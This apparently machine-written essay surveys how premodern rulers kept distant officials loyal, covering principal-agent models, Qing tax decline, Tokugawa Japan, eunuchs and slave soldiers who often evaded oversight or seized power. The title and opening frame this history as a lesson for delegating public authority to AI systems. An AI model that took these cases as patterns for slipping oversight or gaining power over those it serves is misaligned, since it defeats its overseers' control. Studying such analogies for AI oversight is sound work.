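# How Empires Tried to Keep Distant Officials Loyal, and What This Suggests About AI Officials

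## Why distant officials stop doing what the ruler wants

Before the telegraph, the ruler of a large territory governed through people he rarely saw. He sent officials out to collect taxes, judge disputes and command garrisons, and he learned how they had done it mostly from their own reports. To make such officials obey, rulers in many parts of the world tried appointing men without heirs, moving officials from post to post, sending inspectors, keeping officials' families at the capital, training officials in moral texts and experimenting with their pay. Governments may come to delegate public authority to AI systems, and the successes and failures of these older methods bear on whether officials copied from one model, with aims set centrally, would end the old problem or bring it back in another form.

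### Principals, agents and disloyalty

Economists call whoever delegates a task the principal, and whoever acts for the principal the agent. In an empire, the principal was usually the ruler and the agent a governor, judge or tax collector. Agency slack is the gap between what the principal wants done and what the agent does. Some slack is innocent, as when an official misreads an order or lacks the men to carry it out. Moral hazard is the temptation to act against the principal that arises because the principal cannot fully observe the agent.

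Distance strengthens that temptation, partly because news travels slowly. In *Size and Dynastic Decline*, a preliminary draft on China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), Sng (2011) reports that news that rebels had taken Wuchang in 1853 took 8 days to reach Beijing, about 1,000 kilometres away. An official report of the highest priority took 10 days to travel between Beijing and Shanghai. Crops, climate and incomes also differ across a large territory, so even a prompt and accurate report may leave the ruler unsure whether the official has done well.

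Disloyal officials can be idle, extract wealth for themselves, or rebel. An idle official lets court cases pile up and murders go unsolved. An official who extracts wealth works hard enough, but partly for himself, by extorting from the population or keeping revenue that belongs to the treasury. A rebel tries to replace the ruler or break away from him, as former Qing administrators in southwestern China did in a major revolt that the court had suppressed by the 1680s. Each offence presents the ruler with a different problem. Idleness brings the official only a little comfort, but it is hard to prove. The victims of extraction know about it but may have no way of telling the ruler. Rebellion is obvious to everyone once it starts, and the rebel has to fear defeat.

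### When an official obeys

A simple inequality captures much of this. An official obeys when

g ≤ pL + v

where g is his gain from disobeying, p the chance that the ruler catches him, L his loss if that happens, and v his own reluctance to disobey, measured in the same units as the gain. The product pL is the expected loss. For rebellion, p is better read as the chance that the revolt fails.

The condition simplifies an argument from Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). Olken's *Corruption Lecture*, a set of slides for an MIT course, restates the argument for a policeman or auditor who earns a wage w, could earn o elsewhere, and is offered a bribe b. If he refuses, he has w. If he accepts, he has w + b if he escapes detection and only o if he is caught, which happens with probability p. He is indifferent when w − o = b(1 − p)/p, which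 rearranges to b = p(w − o + b). The right-hand side is pL, so the loss L consists of the extra pay he earns over his next-best job and the bribe he fails to keep. The condition adds the term v for officials who would dislike taking the bribe even if nobody could find out.

Suppose a magistrate has no scruples (v = 0) and can pocket 1,000 taels of silver (a tael was about 37 grams). If the chance of catching him is 0.25, he obeys only when getting caught would cost him at least 4,000 taels. In a remote province where the chance is 0.05, it would have to cost him at least 20,000 taels. According to Sng's draft, a Qing county magistrate had a yearly salary of 45 to 80 taels and an official supplement of 400 to 2,259, so 20,000 taels was more than eight years' legal income for even the best paid.

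In theory, a huge punishment with a tiny chance of detection deters cheating as well as close supervision does, and costs far less. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) asked why American firms ignore this advice and spend heavily on watching their staff. One way to increase the penalty is for each worker to post a bond, which he forfeits if the firm catches him cheating. But workers may lack the money, and the firm may accuse an innocent worker, either by mistake or to keep the bond. Dickens and colleagues doubted that these obstacles explained much of what American employers do, and put more weight on legal limits to penalties and on the damage that harsh schemes do to morale. The obstacles look more serious for an emperor. He had poor information about distant counties, and no court could stop him from seizing an innocent man's property. This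 inability to bind himself also shaped how he could pay his officials. Extreme penalties can also make rebellion more likely, because an official who already faces death for theft risks little more by rebelling.

Inspection alone punishes nobody, so p has to be the chance that somebody looks, recognises the offence, can prove it and then acts on the proof. Olken describes an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia that raised the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent. The share of road spending that could not be accounted for fell from about 28 per cent to about 19 per cent. Auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as missing receipts, that would not support a criminal charge. Officials' relatives also became more likely to get paid work on the projects, which the auditors did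 not check. The chance p may also depend on how other officials behave. In another of Olken's examples, the chance of detection falls as corruption spreads, so the same wage and penalties can sustain either a mostly honest service or a mostly corrupt one.

Rulers' methods affect different terms of the condition. Appointing eunuchs, enslaved soldiers or celibate clergy mainly lowers g, since a man without heirs has less use for a stolen fortune or a throne of his own. It may also raise L if he has no protector except the ruler. Rotation and bans on serving at home lower g by weakening an official's outside ties to kin, friends, land and local allies, whose interests compete with the ruler's. Inspectors and censors raise p. Hostages raise L, and so does generous pay, because it makes the post worth keeping. Examinations and moral training are meant to change v. Under tax farming, the collector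 owes the ruler a fixed sum and keeps the rest, so pocketing the surplus is not disobedience.

### How distance keeps taxes low

The inequality concerns a single official. In *Size and dynastic decline*, the published article that grew out of the draft, Sng (2014) uses similar reasoning to explain a whole empire's finances, and argues that China's size was one reason for its relative decline in the nineteenth century.

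In the draft's version of the model, a tax official collects what the ruler demands and adds a surcharge for himself. He spares the local elite, who can complain to the ruler, and takes the surcharge from the peasants, who cannot. The more he takes, the likelier the ruler is to notice, and the risk climbs faster and faster. Write s for the surcharge as a share of peasant income Y, q(s) for the chance of detection and U for the punishment. The official chooses s to make sY − q(s)U as large as possible, and he stops where

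Y = q′(s)U

that is, where a slightly higher surcharge would add as much expected punishment as money. Distance makes q(s) flatter, because a ruler with poor information has trouble telling a greedy official from a moderate one. Each extra unit of surcharge then adds less risk, and the official takes more.

Peasants revolt if the ruler's tax and the officials' surcharges together exceed what they will bear. An individual official has little reason to worry about this, because his own surcharge hardly changes the total across the empire and his son will not inherit his post. The ruler does have to worry, so he sets his tax low enough to leave room for the surcharges he expects.

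Suppose that peasants tolerate losing at most 30 of every 100 units of income to officials and taxes combined. Near the capital, officials take 10, so the ruler can tax 20. Far away, officials take 22, so he can tax only 8. The distant peasant pays as much as the one near the capital, but the treasury gets less than half as much from him. A state can therefore be poor even when its taxpayers are heavily burdened. The ruler also has a reason to keep his administration thin in distant regions, because every additional layer of officials needs supervisors and the revenue there barely covers the expense.

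Economic growth can reduce the ruler's revenue, because a richer county gives officials more to steal. If the chance of detection rises with the square of the surcharge, the official's preferred surcharge rises in proportion to income. Suppose incomes in the example grow by a fifth. Near the capital, the surcharge rises from 10 per cent to 12 and the tax falls to 18 per cent, but the ruler's revenue still rises from 20 to 21.6 because he taxes a larger income. In the distant province, the surcharge rises from 22 per cent to 26.4, which leaves room for a tax of only 3.6 per cent, and revenue falls from 8 to about 4.3. These figures are invented, but they follow the pattern in Sng's model, where growth beyond some level of prosperity reduces the ruler's revenue, and a ruler with worse information reaches that level sooner.

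### The Qing records

The 2014 article reports that the Qing state kept taxes and administration light, especially far from Beijing, and that its fiscal capacity shrank steadily during the prosperous eighteenth century. The details here come from the 2011 draft, and some may have changed before publication.

Sng compared prefectures, the administrative level above the county, in 1820. Land tax per head was lower in prefectures farther from Beijing, after allowing for population density, area and elevation. Counties were also sparser farther from Beijing, after allowing for population density, even when Sng left out every prefecture more than 2,000 kilometres from the capital. The Qing do not seem to have simply inherited this pattern, because distance from the earlier capitals of Kaifeng or Nanjing did not predict the density of counties in the same way. The fall in the number of counties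 after the Sui dynasty reunified China also fits. Three rival states governed about 2,300 counties between them in the sixth century, and less than fifty years later the reunified country had 1,255.

The regressions establish that taxes were light and administration thin far from Beijing, but they are weaker evidence of why. The model offers an explanation. However, the regressions include no measure of extortion, and other things that change with distance from the capital could also explain part of the pattern.

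China's population grew from under 150 million in 1650 to over 400 million in 1850. Sng estimates that Qing tax revenue would have fed and clothed 9.6 per cent of the population in 1685, 5.4 per cent in 1753 and 2.3 per cent in 1848. In real terms, revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century, long before the rebellions and foreign wars usually blamed for the dynasty's weakness.

Inflation may explain part of this decline. The land tax was a fixed sum of silver per plot, so its real value fell as prices rose, even if nobody decided to lower it. The accounts alone can't show whether the ruler was being prudent or the tax was simply left unchanged. The later period of falling prices is better evidence, because the real burden of a fixed tax would then have grown. The court granted waivers and postponements, and Sng calculates that waivers and exemptions came to 14.1 per cent of the land tax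 in 1812 and 14.2 per cent in 1848. This is roughly how a ruler who feared revolt would behave.

Sng cites an estimate that an average magistrate in the early nineteenth century took in 30,000 taels a year beyond his legal income. For some 1,500 magistrates, that comes to 45 million taels a year, more than the roughly 40 million in tax silver that reached the treasury each year in the 1840s. Sng grants that the accuracy of such estimates is open to question. Even if the true figure were half as large, the magistrates' private takings would have equaled more than half of that tax silver.

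### China and Japan

To study how an empire's size matters, Sng and Moriguchi compare Qing China with Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1600 to 1868. Both countries depended on small-scale rice farming, had stable autocratic governments, and drew on Confucian ideas of benevolent rule. But the shogun directly controlled only about 15 per cent of Japan's arable land. Some 260 lords ran the rest almost independently, and Sng and Moriguchi treat each domain as a separate small dictatorship. In their model, a ruler can audit only some of his regions, and the more regions he has, the less likely each one is to be audited.

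Japan's advantage over China was mostly that it had less ground to cover. China proper, the eighteen provinces that held nearly all of the Qing population, was about twelve times the size of Japan and almost ninety times the size of the shogun's own domain. The shogun had 40 to 50 local magistrates, who reported directly to his cabinet, while the emperor had about 1,500, who reported through prefectures and provinces. An urgent message covered the 520 kilometres between Edo (now Tokyo) and Osaka in 4 days, only slightly faster than the Chinese relay.

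Both governments let subjects bypass local officials and send complaints directly to the ruler. The shogunate investigated each petition, punished people who made false ones, and got useful information from the system. Two Qing emperors, Qianlong and Jiaqing, also invited petitions but soon reversed themselves because far more arrived than they could check.

Sng and Moriguchi estimate that on the eve of the Opium War of 1839–1842, China's Qing state collected at most 2 per cent of national income, while Japan's shogunate collected more than 15 per cent. The shogun's land tax revenue grew with the population until the early eighteenth century, when both levelled off. Qing revenue fell while the population kept growing. Evidence on corruption is patchier, but it also suggests that the problem was worse in China. Japanese sources from the 1790s and 1860s put ordinary gifts and bribes at 1.0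 to 1.6 per cent of a locality's output, and in one of the worst scandals the shogunate prosecuted, bribes came to 12.8 per cent. An estimate for China puts officials' extralegal income above 20 per cent of agricultural output in 1850.

Low revenue affected ordinary people. Emergency grain in China's public granaries fell from 0.065 koku (a Japanese measure of about 180 litres) per person in 1751 to 0.025 in 1850. In the Japanese shogun's domain, emergency grain rose from under 0.038 koku per person in 1751 to 0.068 in 1861.

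The comparison with Japan weakens two familiar explanations of China's low taxes, that the country faced no rival states and that Confucian rulers thought light taxation a duty. Both were also true of Japan, where taxes were high. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of size, because the two countries also collected taxes differently. Japanese rulers taxed the village as a whole and left its leaders to divide the bill, so magistrates seldom dealt with individual peasants and had fewer chances to extort money from them. China had tried a similar arrangement under the previous dynasty, but it broke down as people moved to open land on the frontier. Sng and Moriguchi leave village responsibility out of their model because they say it would only strengthen their result. Including it would widen the predicted gap between the two countries, but some of the gap would then be due to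 village responsibility rather than distance. A large empire could still be worth having despite the revenue lost to its officials, since the emperor's total revenue remained far greater than the shogun's throughout.

### Discretion that looks like corruption

More inspectors would not have solved the emperor's problem, because much of what a dishonest magistrate did looked like what an honest one had to do. The tax quota was the amount due at the treasury, so the court let magistrates collect extra to cover weighing, melting and carrying the silver. Where silver was scarce, peasants paid in copper coins, and the magistrate set the exchange rate. Costs and prices varied so much between counties that no single surcharge or rate could have suited them all.

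Suppose two magistrates each add 20 per cent to the land tax. One governs a mountain county where collection and transport cost 18 per cent. The other governs a county beside a canal, where they cost 8 per cent, and pockets the other 12. Their accounts look identical from Beijing. A uniform limit of 10 per cent would leave the mountain county unable to deliver its quota, while a limit of 20 would let the canal magistrate keep stealing. The emperor would need to know the local costs to tell the two apart, and he could learn them only from the magistrates or from somebody else he could not watch.

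The Qing emperor Kangxi once said in private that he would count a magistrate honest if his surcharge stayed within 10 per cent. Under Yongzheng (reigned 1723–1735), the court legalised a surcharge to pay for local administration. The rate varied by province and averaged about 12 per cent. For a while, the legal rates gave inspectors a standard to check against. But prices then rose unevenly across the country, so the approved rates stopped covering costs in some places, and magistrates could again claim, sometimes truthfully, that they had to collect extra.

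The same uncertainty limits how hard a ruler can punish. In an extension of the model, Sng supposes that some officials are incorruptible but still face a small chance, q(0), of a false accusation. An honest man will serve only if the satisfaction of honest work, H, exceeds the labour of the post, K, plus the expected punishment from a false accusation. The ruler therefore cannot set the punishment higher than (H − K)/q(0) without driving honest people out of office. If the risk of false accusation doubles, the highest usable punishment halves. With poor information, the ruler therefore catches fewer of the guilty and must punish those he does catch more lightly. K also rises with the number of people each magistrate governs, which lowers the limit further. Qing practice was lenient in roughly this way. The statutes prescribed beatings for extorting even less than one tael, yet of the more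 than 400 officials impeached for corruption between 1736 and 1795, the authorities prosecuted very few.

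## Eunuchs as officials without heirs

A ruler who can neither watch his officials closely nor punish them severely can still choose what kind of person to appoint. From the first millennium BC until the early twentieth century, monarchs in China, the Middle East and the Mediterranean gave some of their most sensitive posts to eunuchs, men who had been castrated, usually as boys. Many eunuchs only guarded the women's quarters, swept courtyards and served meals, but others ran the imperial household, handled state papers, governed provinces and led armies.

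### Why a childless servant looked safe

Part of what an official gains by stealing goes to his descendants. Suppose a governor could steal 10,000 taels, spend 3,000 himself and leave 7,000 to his sons. If he cares about their wealth as much as his own, his gain g is 10,000 taels. With no scruples and a 0.25 chance of getting caught, he stays honest only if he would lose at least 40,000 when caught. A man with no heirs gains 3,000 from the same theft, so a loss of 12,000 is enough. The difference should be larger for rebellion, since a throne is worth most to a man who can found a dynasty.

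Contempt for eunuchs was supposed to raise L, on the other side of the condition. *Inside the World of the Eunuch* (Dale, 2018) explains that a colloquial Chinese term for castration meant "leaving home", a phrase also used for becoming a monk. The eunuch had damaged the body his parents gave him and could not continue their line, both serious offences against Confucian duty. Rulers expected society to shun him and his family to disown him. A disgraced eunuch had few places to go, unlike a nobleman, who could return to his estates and relatives.

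The sociologist Lewis Coser discussed eunuchs in *The Political Functions of Eunuchism* (1964) and extended the argument to other outsiders, including Jewish financiers at European courts, in *The Alien as a Servant of Power* (1972). In the later paper, he argued that a ruler who wants to free himself from nobles and bureaucrats turns to people with no roots in the country, because they depend on him totally and cannot accumulate power of their own. There is good historical evidence for the claim of dependence, at least for individual eunuchs. But eunuchs as a group sometimes accumulated a great deal of power, and they often had more roots in the country than the theory allows.

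*Celibate and Childless Men in Power* (Höfert, Mesley and Tolino 2018), a collection of studies of eunuchs and bishops, challenges the familiar picture of the eunuch as a foreign slave without a family. Research since about 2000 has traced most eunuchs of China's Tang dynasty (618–907) to the region around the capital, rather than to slave markets in the far south, as historians once believed. From the ninth century, the Byzantine court also recruited eunuchs from families within the empire. These men had parents, brothers and nephews nearby.

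### The chamberlain who takes the blame

In the later Roman Empire, most court eunuchs came from outside the borders because Roman law forbade castration on Roman soil. In *Eunuchs in Politics in the Later Roman Empire*, Hopkins (1963) tried to explain why these barbarian-born slaves held so much power in an aristocratic society. Part of his answer is that the emperor had become a sacred figure, hidden from most subjects by elaborate ceremony. The eunuchs of the bedchamber saw him every day and could gossip with him as they worked. Everyone else needed somebody to speak for them, and the eunuchs could charge for it. When Theodosius I accused a governor named Gerontius of corruption, Gerontius barely escaped by putting his whole fortune at the eunuchs' disposal.

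A go-between was also useful to the emperor. Hopkins compares the eunuchs with the Court Jews of early modern Germany, who absorbed much of the anger at measures their princes had initiated. The Court Jews grew rich, but they lived in isolation and risked sudden denunciation. A Roman chamberlain could likewise take the blame for turning away a petitioner. When the future emperor Julian failed to get an audience with his cousin Constantius II, he was never sure whether the chief eunuch Eusebius had kept him out or Constantius did not want to see him.

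That uncertainty also protected the eunuch. If petitioners could not tell whose decision it was, Eusebius could turn away people the emperor would have wanted to see, including anyone who came to complain about Eusebius. The *Historia Augusta*, a collection of imperial biographies, claims that eunuchs misreport the emperor's replies and try above all to keep him uninformed (discussed in Tougher 2015, *Eunuchs in the East, Men in the West*). An official who controls access to the ruler can therefore reduce p, the chance that the ruler finds him out.

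The eunuch Eutropius, a former slave, became grand chamberlain to the emperor Arcadius and in 395 replaced the prefect Rufinus as the emperor's chief adviser. He took part in military affairs and had statues in public places. An ancient church historian cited by Hopkins thought that castration had merely redirected his ambition: since Eutropius could not hope to be emperor, he persuaded Arcadius to make him patrician and consul instead. He became consul in 399 but went into exile on Cyprus the same year, and an imperial order had his statues and portraits removed from every city and town. An emperor probably could not have disposed of the head of a great senatorial family so easily, which seems to support Coser's point about dependence.

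### The Tang palace army

The second Tang emperor, Taizong (reigned 626–649), tried to limit eunuchs to guarding gates and serving meals, and barred them from the top ranks. A century later, under Xuanzong, more than 1,000 of them reportedly wore the purple and crimson robes of senior officials. But they gained an army because other people were disloyal. In 755 a frontier general, An Lushan, began a rebellion that lasted until 763 and nearly destroyed the dynasty. The court survived, but military governors in the provinces became largely independent of it.

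Michael Hoeckelmann, in his chapter for Höfert and colleagues, describes another revolt, which drove the emperor from his capital, Chang'an, in 763. Most of the military governors waited to see who would win. The eunuch Yu Chao'en took command of a frontier force called the Army of Divine Strategies and brought the emperor home. He then quartered the army in the palace. The episode is a strong example of why a ruler might prefer eunuch officials, since the generals with families and provinces of their own had stood aside.

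Yu soon fell from favour and died violently, but other eunuchs took his place. By the early ninth century, eunuchs commanded both wings of the palace army and supervised the generals in the provinces. Eunuchs also headed the office that passed documents between the emperor and his ministers, which let them read ministers' proposals and eventually issue edicts themselves.

In the Sweet Dew Incident of 835, the emperor Wenzong approved a plot to kill the leading eunuchs. Officials announced that sweet dew, a sign of heaven's favour, had fallen in a courtyard where soldiers lay hidden. The eunuchs who went to inspect it discovered the trap, hurried the emperor back into the inner palace and called out their troops. According to Cartwright, in *Eunuchs in Ancient China*, they killed over 1,000 people and publicly executed three chancellors with their families.

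The theory that a despised man fears losing his master's favour depends on the loss L being real, which it is only if somebody will carry out the ruler's order to punish him. By 835, the soldiers nearest the emperor took their orders from eunuchs. Officials hated the eunuchs as much as ever, and this may have made the eunuchs less willing to give up control of the emperor, because they expected to be massacred if they lost it.

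None of the eunuchs could become emperor, so they helped decide who would. Princes grew up secluded in the palace among women and eunuchs, and rival groups of eunuchs backed rival princes. Hoeckelmann reports that the palace army deposed and killed several emperors during the ninth century. He also notes that the highest eunuch posts changed hands at each succession, because every new emperor brought in eunuchs he already knew. Each eunuch therefore still depended on an emperor's favour, even when no emperor could govern without eunuchs.

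Removing the palace eunuchs took an army larger than their own. Early in the tenth century Zhu Wen, a provincial warlord, had them massacred, and in 907 he ended the Tang dynasty and took the throne. The eunuchs had bullied and murdered emperors, but unlike Zhu Wen, they had needed the dynasty to continue.

### The Eastern Depot

The founder of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) abolished the post of chancellor. This left his successors with more paperwork than they could manage, so they turned to secretaries and eunuchs. Macmillan's *Problems with the Imperial Institution*, a textbook account, adds that emperors often found eunuchs more agreeable than civil servants, who lectured them on morality and sometimes protested in public.

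In 1420 the Yongle emperor set up the Eastern Depot, a secret service under eunuch control, to investigate suspected corruption and sedition among regular officials. Its agents could imprison, beat and torture suspects, and the eunuchs had their own prison. The Depot raised p for ordinary officials but did much less to raise it for the eunuchs, since a complaint against them might have to pass through their own offices. They could also open an investigation of anyone who accused them.

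Liu Jin dominated the government under the young Zhengde emperor until a fellow eunuch accused him of planning a revolt and the emperor had him executed in 1510. Wei Zhongxian controlled the Depot in the 1620s and used it to destroy his opponents in the civil service. Howard (2014), in *Eunuchs popularized in 'Game of Thrones' have historical parallels to Imperial China*, writes that he nearly usurped power from the second-to-last Ming emperor. When that emperor died in 1627, his successor dismissed Wei, who killed himself within months. Both men terrified officials, but neither survived losing the emperor's support. Unlike their Tang predecessors, they did not command the only soldiers who mattered, so an emperor who decided to remove them could do so.

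Historians disagree on how many eunuchs the Ming employed. Macmillan gives 70,000 in the mid-sixteenth century, only 10,000 of them in the capital. Dale, citing another historian, gives a peak of 100,000. She also writes that the succeeding Qing dynasty limited itself to about 3,300 at most, and that this was 3 to 5 per cent of the Ming number, which would put the Ming total between 66,000 and 110,000. Even the lowest of these figures is enormous, but most palace eunuchs never had any political influence.

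### Generals who could not be emperor

Byzantines expected their emperor to be physically whole, which barred eunuchs from the throne. An emperor who feared successful generals therefore had a reason to give armies to eunuchs. In 551 Justinian gave the supreme command in Italy to his eunuch chamberlain Narses, who defeated the Ostrogoths and recovered much of the country. A general who was not a eunuch might have been a plausible candidate for emperor after such victories.

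The bar did not deter everyone. Rebels murdered the governor of Byzantine Italy in 615, and Emperor Heraclius, who was busy fighting Persia, sent the eunuch chamberlain Eleutherius to restore order. Stewart (2017) judges in *Breaking Down Barriers* that he largely succeeded. But in 619 Eleutherius proclaimed himself emperor, and his own soldiers killed him on the way to Rome. Castration may have made such an attempt less likely to succeed, but a governor who had troops and was far from a busy emperor was still tempted to try.

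Basil Lekapenos, the illegitimate son of one emperor, spent decades close to the throne but never became emperor himself. He raised men and supplies for the coup that made Nikephoros Phokas emperor in 963. Lekapenos kept his office after John Tzimiskes murdered Nikephoros in 969, and he governed for the young Basil II after John died in 976. John had been angry to discover that Lekapenos had taken over estates the army had only recently won back, and the historian Leo the Deacon linked the quarrel to John's death. A man without children could evidently still want property for himself. Basil II exiled Lekapenos in 985 and later annulled his decrees.

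### Adopted sons, brothers and nephews

The argument that eunuchs are loyal because they have no heirs fails if they can adopt. In the earlier example, a eunuch who adopts a son and cares about him has the same 10,000 taels to gain as any other governor. Chinese emperors repeatedly let eunuchs adopt. In about 130, Emperor Shun of the Han dynasty let eunuchs pass titles and land to one adopted son. A palace eunuch adopted the father of the general Cao Cao (155–220), who became the most powerful man in the collapsing empire. Cao Cao's son, the eunuch's adoptive great-grandson, deposed the last Han emperor and founded the Wei dynasty.

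The Tang made a similar concession in 791, when Emperor Dezong allowed eunuchs of the fifth rank and above to adopt one boy, under ten years old and from their own lineage, but eunuchs ignored these limits. One late Tang eunuch, Yang Fugong, supposedly adopted 600 sons, many of them army officers. Hoeckelmann advises against taking the number literally, but adoption certainly connected eunuchs at court with military men outside it. Yu Chao'en's adopted son, for example, was not a eunuch and had fought for An Lushan before changing sides. Some eunuchs also married. Although the use of eunuchs was meant to cut officials off from society, poorer families without the connections for an official career could advance by giving a daughter or a son to a eunuch household.

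In Byzantium, where more eunuchs had living relatives nearby, brothers and nephews mattered more than adopted sons. The best example is John the Orphanotrophos, a eunuch and monk from a humble family whose title came from running an orphanage. As a eunuch, John was barred from the throne, but his relatives were still eligible. He introduced his brother Michael at court, and when Emperor Romanos III died in 1034, the widowed empress Zoe married Michael, who became Emperor Michael IV. John then ran much of the government and was particularly skilled in finance.

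Tougher's chapter in Höfert and colleagues draws on the historian Michael Psellos, who knew John personally. In Psellos's account, John's other brothers behaved badly, and John calmed the emperor's anger and won them permission to do as they liked. He did not fully approve of them, but he cared for his family. His relatives gave him a reason to divert the power of the state, though a childless servant was supposed to be free of such conflicts of loyalty. When Michael IV died in 1041, the throne went to John's nephew, Michael V, who knew that John was still like a father to the whole family. The new emperor soon exiled him.

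Other eunuchs looked after their kin on a smaller scale. Wei Zhongxian obtained a noble title for a nephew. An Ottoman chief eunuch of the 1620s brought his brother to Istanbul, and the brother became grand vizier, the sultan's first minister. Bishops, who could not have legitimate children either, often raised and promoted their nephews.

A ruler could try to prevent all this by recruiting only foreigners, taking them young and forbidding adoption. But eunuchs still lived and worked together for decades, and outsiders' contempt for them gave them a common interest, so they formed factions even when they weren't related. And a man with no one to provide for may still enjoy wealth and power while he is alive, as Eutropius apparently did.

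### What the scholars had against them

Almost all surviving accounts of powerful eunuchs come from their rivals. Officials who had spent years studying the Confucian classics wrote China's dynastic histories, and they resented men who reached the emperor without any such education. The historian Shih-shan Henry Tsai, whose work Newswise describes, says that these scholars felt threatened by Ming eunuchs and blamed them for many of the dynasties' failures. Hopkins raises a similar worry about Rome, that chroniclers may have attributed events to eunuchs when they had no other explanation. It was also safer for chroniclers to blame a eunuch than the emperor.

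Claudian, the poet who gives some of the fullest and most insulting descriptions of Eutropius, wrote for the rival western court and its general Stilicho. He portrayed Eutropius as an old woman in a consul's robe. His poems are poor evidence of how well Eutropius governed, though they are good evidence of what the western court wanted people to think. Hopkins notes that critics accused eunuchs and Court Jews of the same ambition, arrogance and greed, and he concludes that their similar social position had produced these traits. But the accusations may also be similar because displaced elites used the same insults against any outsider who influenced the ruler.

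Since the mid-twentieth century, archaeologists in China have recovered about 100 tomb inscriptions for Tang eunuchs, their wives and their adopted children. These present eunuchs as family men with civil and military virtues. The inscriptions are eulogies that follow set formulas, so they are no more neutral than the chronicles. But they also record the offices that eunuchs held, so the evidence that eunuchs occupied high military posts does not come only from their enemies. The eunuchs' intentions, and how much they stole, are much harder to establish. Psellos is unusually helpful here because his portrait of John is mixed. He calls John shrewd, hard-working and honest with the emperor, but also greedy and changeable.

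The chronicles also describe only a small and unrepresentative share of eunuchs, which matters more for judging eunuchs as a type of official. The two standard histories of the Tang contain biographies of 15 and 21 eunuchs, many of them the same men, although more than 1,000 reportedly held senior rank in a single reign. Dale makes the same complaint about later periods, where a few notorious figures have come to represent thousands of servants who never had any power. Chroniclers had little to write about eunuchs who obeyed. The records therefore show how eunuchs betrayed rulers, but not whether they did so more or less often than officials with sons.

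## Slave soldiers and slave administrators

Castration kept officials from having heirs. Several Muslim rulers instead took men from their families but left them able to have children. They bought or seized boys and young men from outside their society, converted them to Islam, trained them for years in their households, and then gave them weapons, provinces and sometimes the highest ministry. In *Slave Soldiers and Islam* (1981), Pipes distinguishes these men from ordinary slaves who happened to fight, because the state acquired and trained them systematically for a professional career.

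A recruit arrived without relatives, land or friends in the country, and often didn't speak its language. Rulers hoped, as they did with eunuchs, that this isolation would lower g and raise L. They also expected the years of training to raise v by making the recruit grateful to the man who had brought him up.

The word "slave" can mislead, because many of these men gained their freedom when they finished training, drew salaries, owned slaves and gave orders to free men. They still depended on the ruler, who controlled promotions and could ruin anyone he had promoted.

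### The Turkish guard at Samarra

The Abbasid caliphs, who governed much of the Islamic world from Iraq, had good reason to want soldiers without local loyalties. Between 811 and 813, two brothers fought over the throne with armies from different parts of the empire. A third brother, al-Mu'tasim, began acquiring Turks from Central Asia while he was still a prince and enlarged the force after he became caliph in 833. Some came directly from the steppe and others from households in Baghdad. Wasif, who later became a general, had worked as an armourer for a Baghdad family before al-Mu'tasim bought him.

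The Turks got on badly with the people of Baghdad. In 836 al-Mu'tasim moved his court and army to Samarra, about 125 kilometres to the north, and gave the Turks their own quarters with shops, baths and mosques. He also provided slave women as wives, so the soldiers could have families without marrying local people. This kept the soldiers apart from everyone else, but also meant that their children would grow up inside the guard.

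Al-Mu'tasim's son al-Mutawakkil tried to reduce the commanders' power and ordered Wasif's estates confiscated. In December 861, Turkish guards killed him. Over the next nine years the commanders and their troops chose and removed one caliph after another. Al-Muntasir died after six months, possibly of poison. The commanders then passed over al-Mutawakkil's other sons and picked a cousin, al-Musta'in. He fled to Baghdad in 865 with Wasif and another general, Bugha the Younger, but the troops who stayed behind proclaimed al-Mu'tazz caliph and won the resulting civil war. Al-Mu'tazz had Bugha executed. In 869 soldiers demanding their pay deposed al-Mu'tazz, and he died in custody. His successor, al-Muhtadi, tried to turn the commanders against one another, and they killed him in 870.

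The guard was divided. Soldiers murdered the Turkish vizier Utamish in 863, when he had been in office for about a year, and killed Wasif in 867. Near the end of the period the ordinary troops rose against their own commanders as well as the court, partly because the commanders had grown rich while the troops went unpaid. These quarrels gave each caliph a chance to find allies, but an alliance with one faction made him a target for the others.

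Offices had also begun to pass from father to son. The soldiers had been recruited because they lacked family ties, but within about thirty years the force had its own leading families. Wasif's son Salih inherited his position and led the removal of al-Mu'tazz. Musa, the son of another general called Bugha, took over his father's offices in 862, defeated Salih, and became the most powerful general in the caliphate.

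It is uncertain how many of these men were slaves. The main modern history of the guard treats them as military slaves, but Schull (2004), reviewing that history in *Matthew S. Gordon, The Breaking of a Thousand Swords*, finds this doubtful. The sources call them clients rather than mamluks (the later term for slave soldiers), which Schull thinks implies they were free Muslims. Schull also points to their salaries and high positions. Other historians accept that the Turks began in slavery but think most were adult war captives who were chosen because they could already fight and who soon left slavery. If so, Samarra is a poor test of what training from boyhood achieves, though it is still a good test of what happens when a ruler depends on one armed group with no ties to anyone else.

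### Egypt's soldiers and their sons

Most of al-Salih Ayyub's troops deserted him in 1239, but his mamluks stayed. After becoming sultan of Egypt in 1240, he bought many more, mainly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and housed a large regiment on an island in the Nile. He died in 1249 during a French crusade. His mamluks helped defeat the crusaders, but his son Turanshah brought his own followers to Egypt and began promoting them over his father's men. The mamluks murdered Turanshah in May 1250, and one of them soon became sultan.

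Both the loyalty and the murder make sense if a mamluk was attached to the particular man who had bought, trained and freed him. Turanshah could not inherit that attachment along with the regiment. Mamluks of the same master also had lasting obligations to one another, like brothers, so after the master died they remained a group with common interests and no patron.

From 1250 most of the sultans were themselves former slaves, so the system had no separate ruler above it. The mamluks kept buying boys abroad, first mostly Turks and later mostly Circassians from the Caucasus. They tried to keep their own sons out of the military elite, which in principle had to be recruited from scratch in every generation. A mamluk's son was a freeborn Muslim who had grown up in Cairo with a family and property, and had not trained in the barracks. He could serve in a less prestigious part of the army or become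 a scholar, but the best commands normally went to men who had been bought abroad as boys.

The exclusion of sons worked better for commanders than for sultans. Qalawun, a mamluk, took the throne in 1279, and his descendants held it with short interruptions until 1382. Later sultans also named their sons as heirs, but a senior commander usually deposed the son within months or a few years. Each new sultan then had to deal with his predecessors' mamluks, who had no reason to be loyal to him, while he bought and promoted his own. More than 45 sultans ruled between 1250 and the Ottoman conquest of 1517, for an average of less than six years each.

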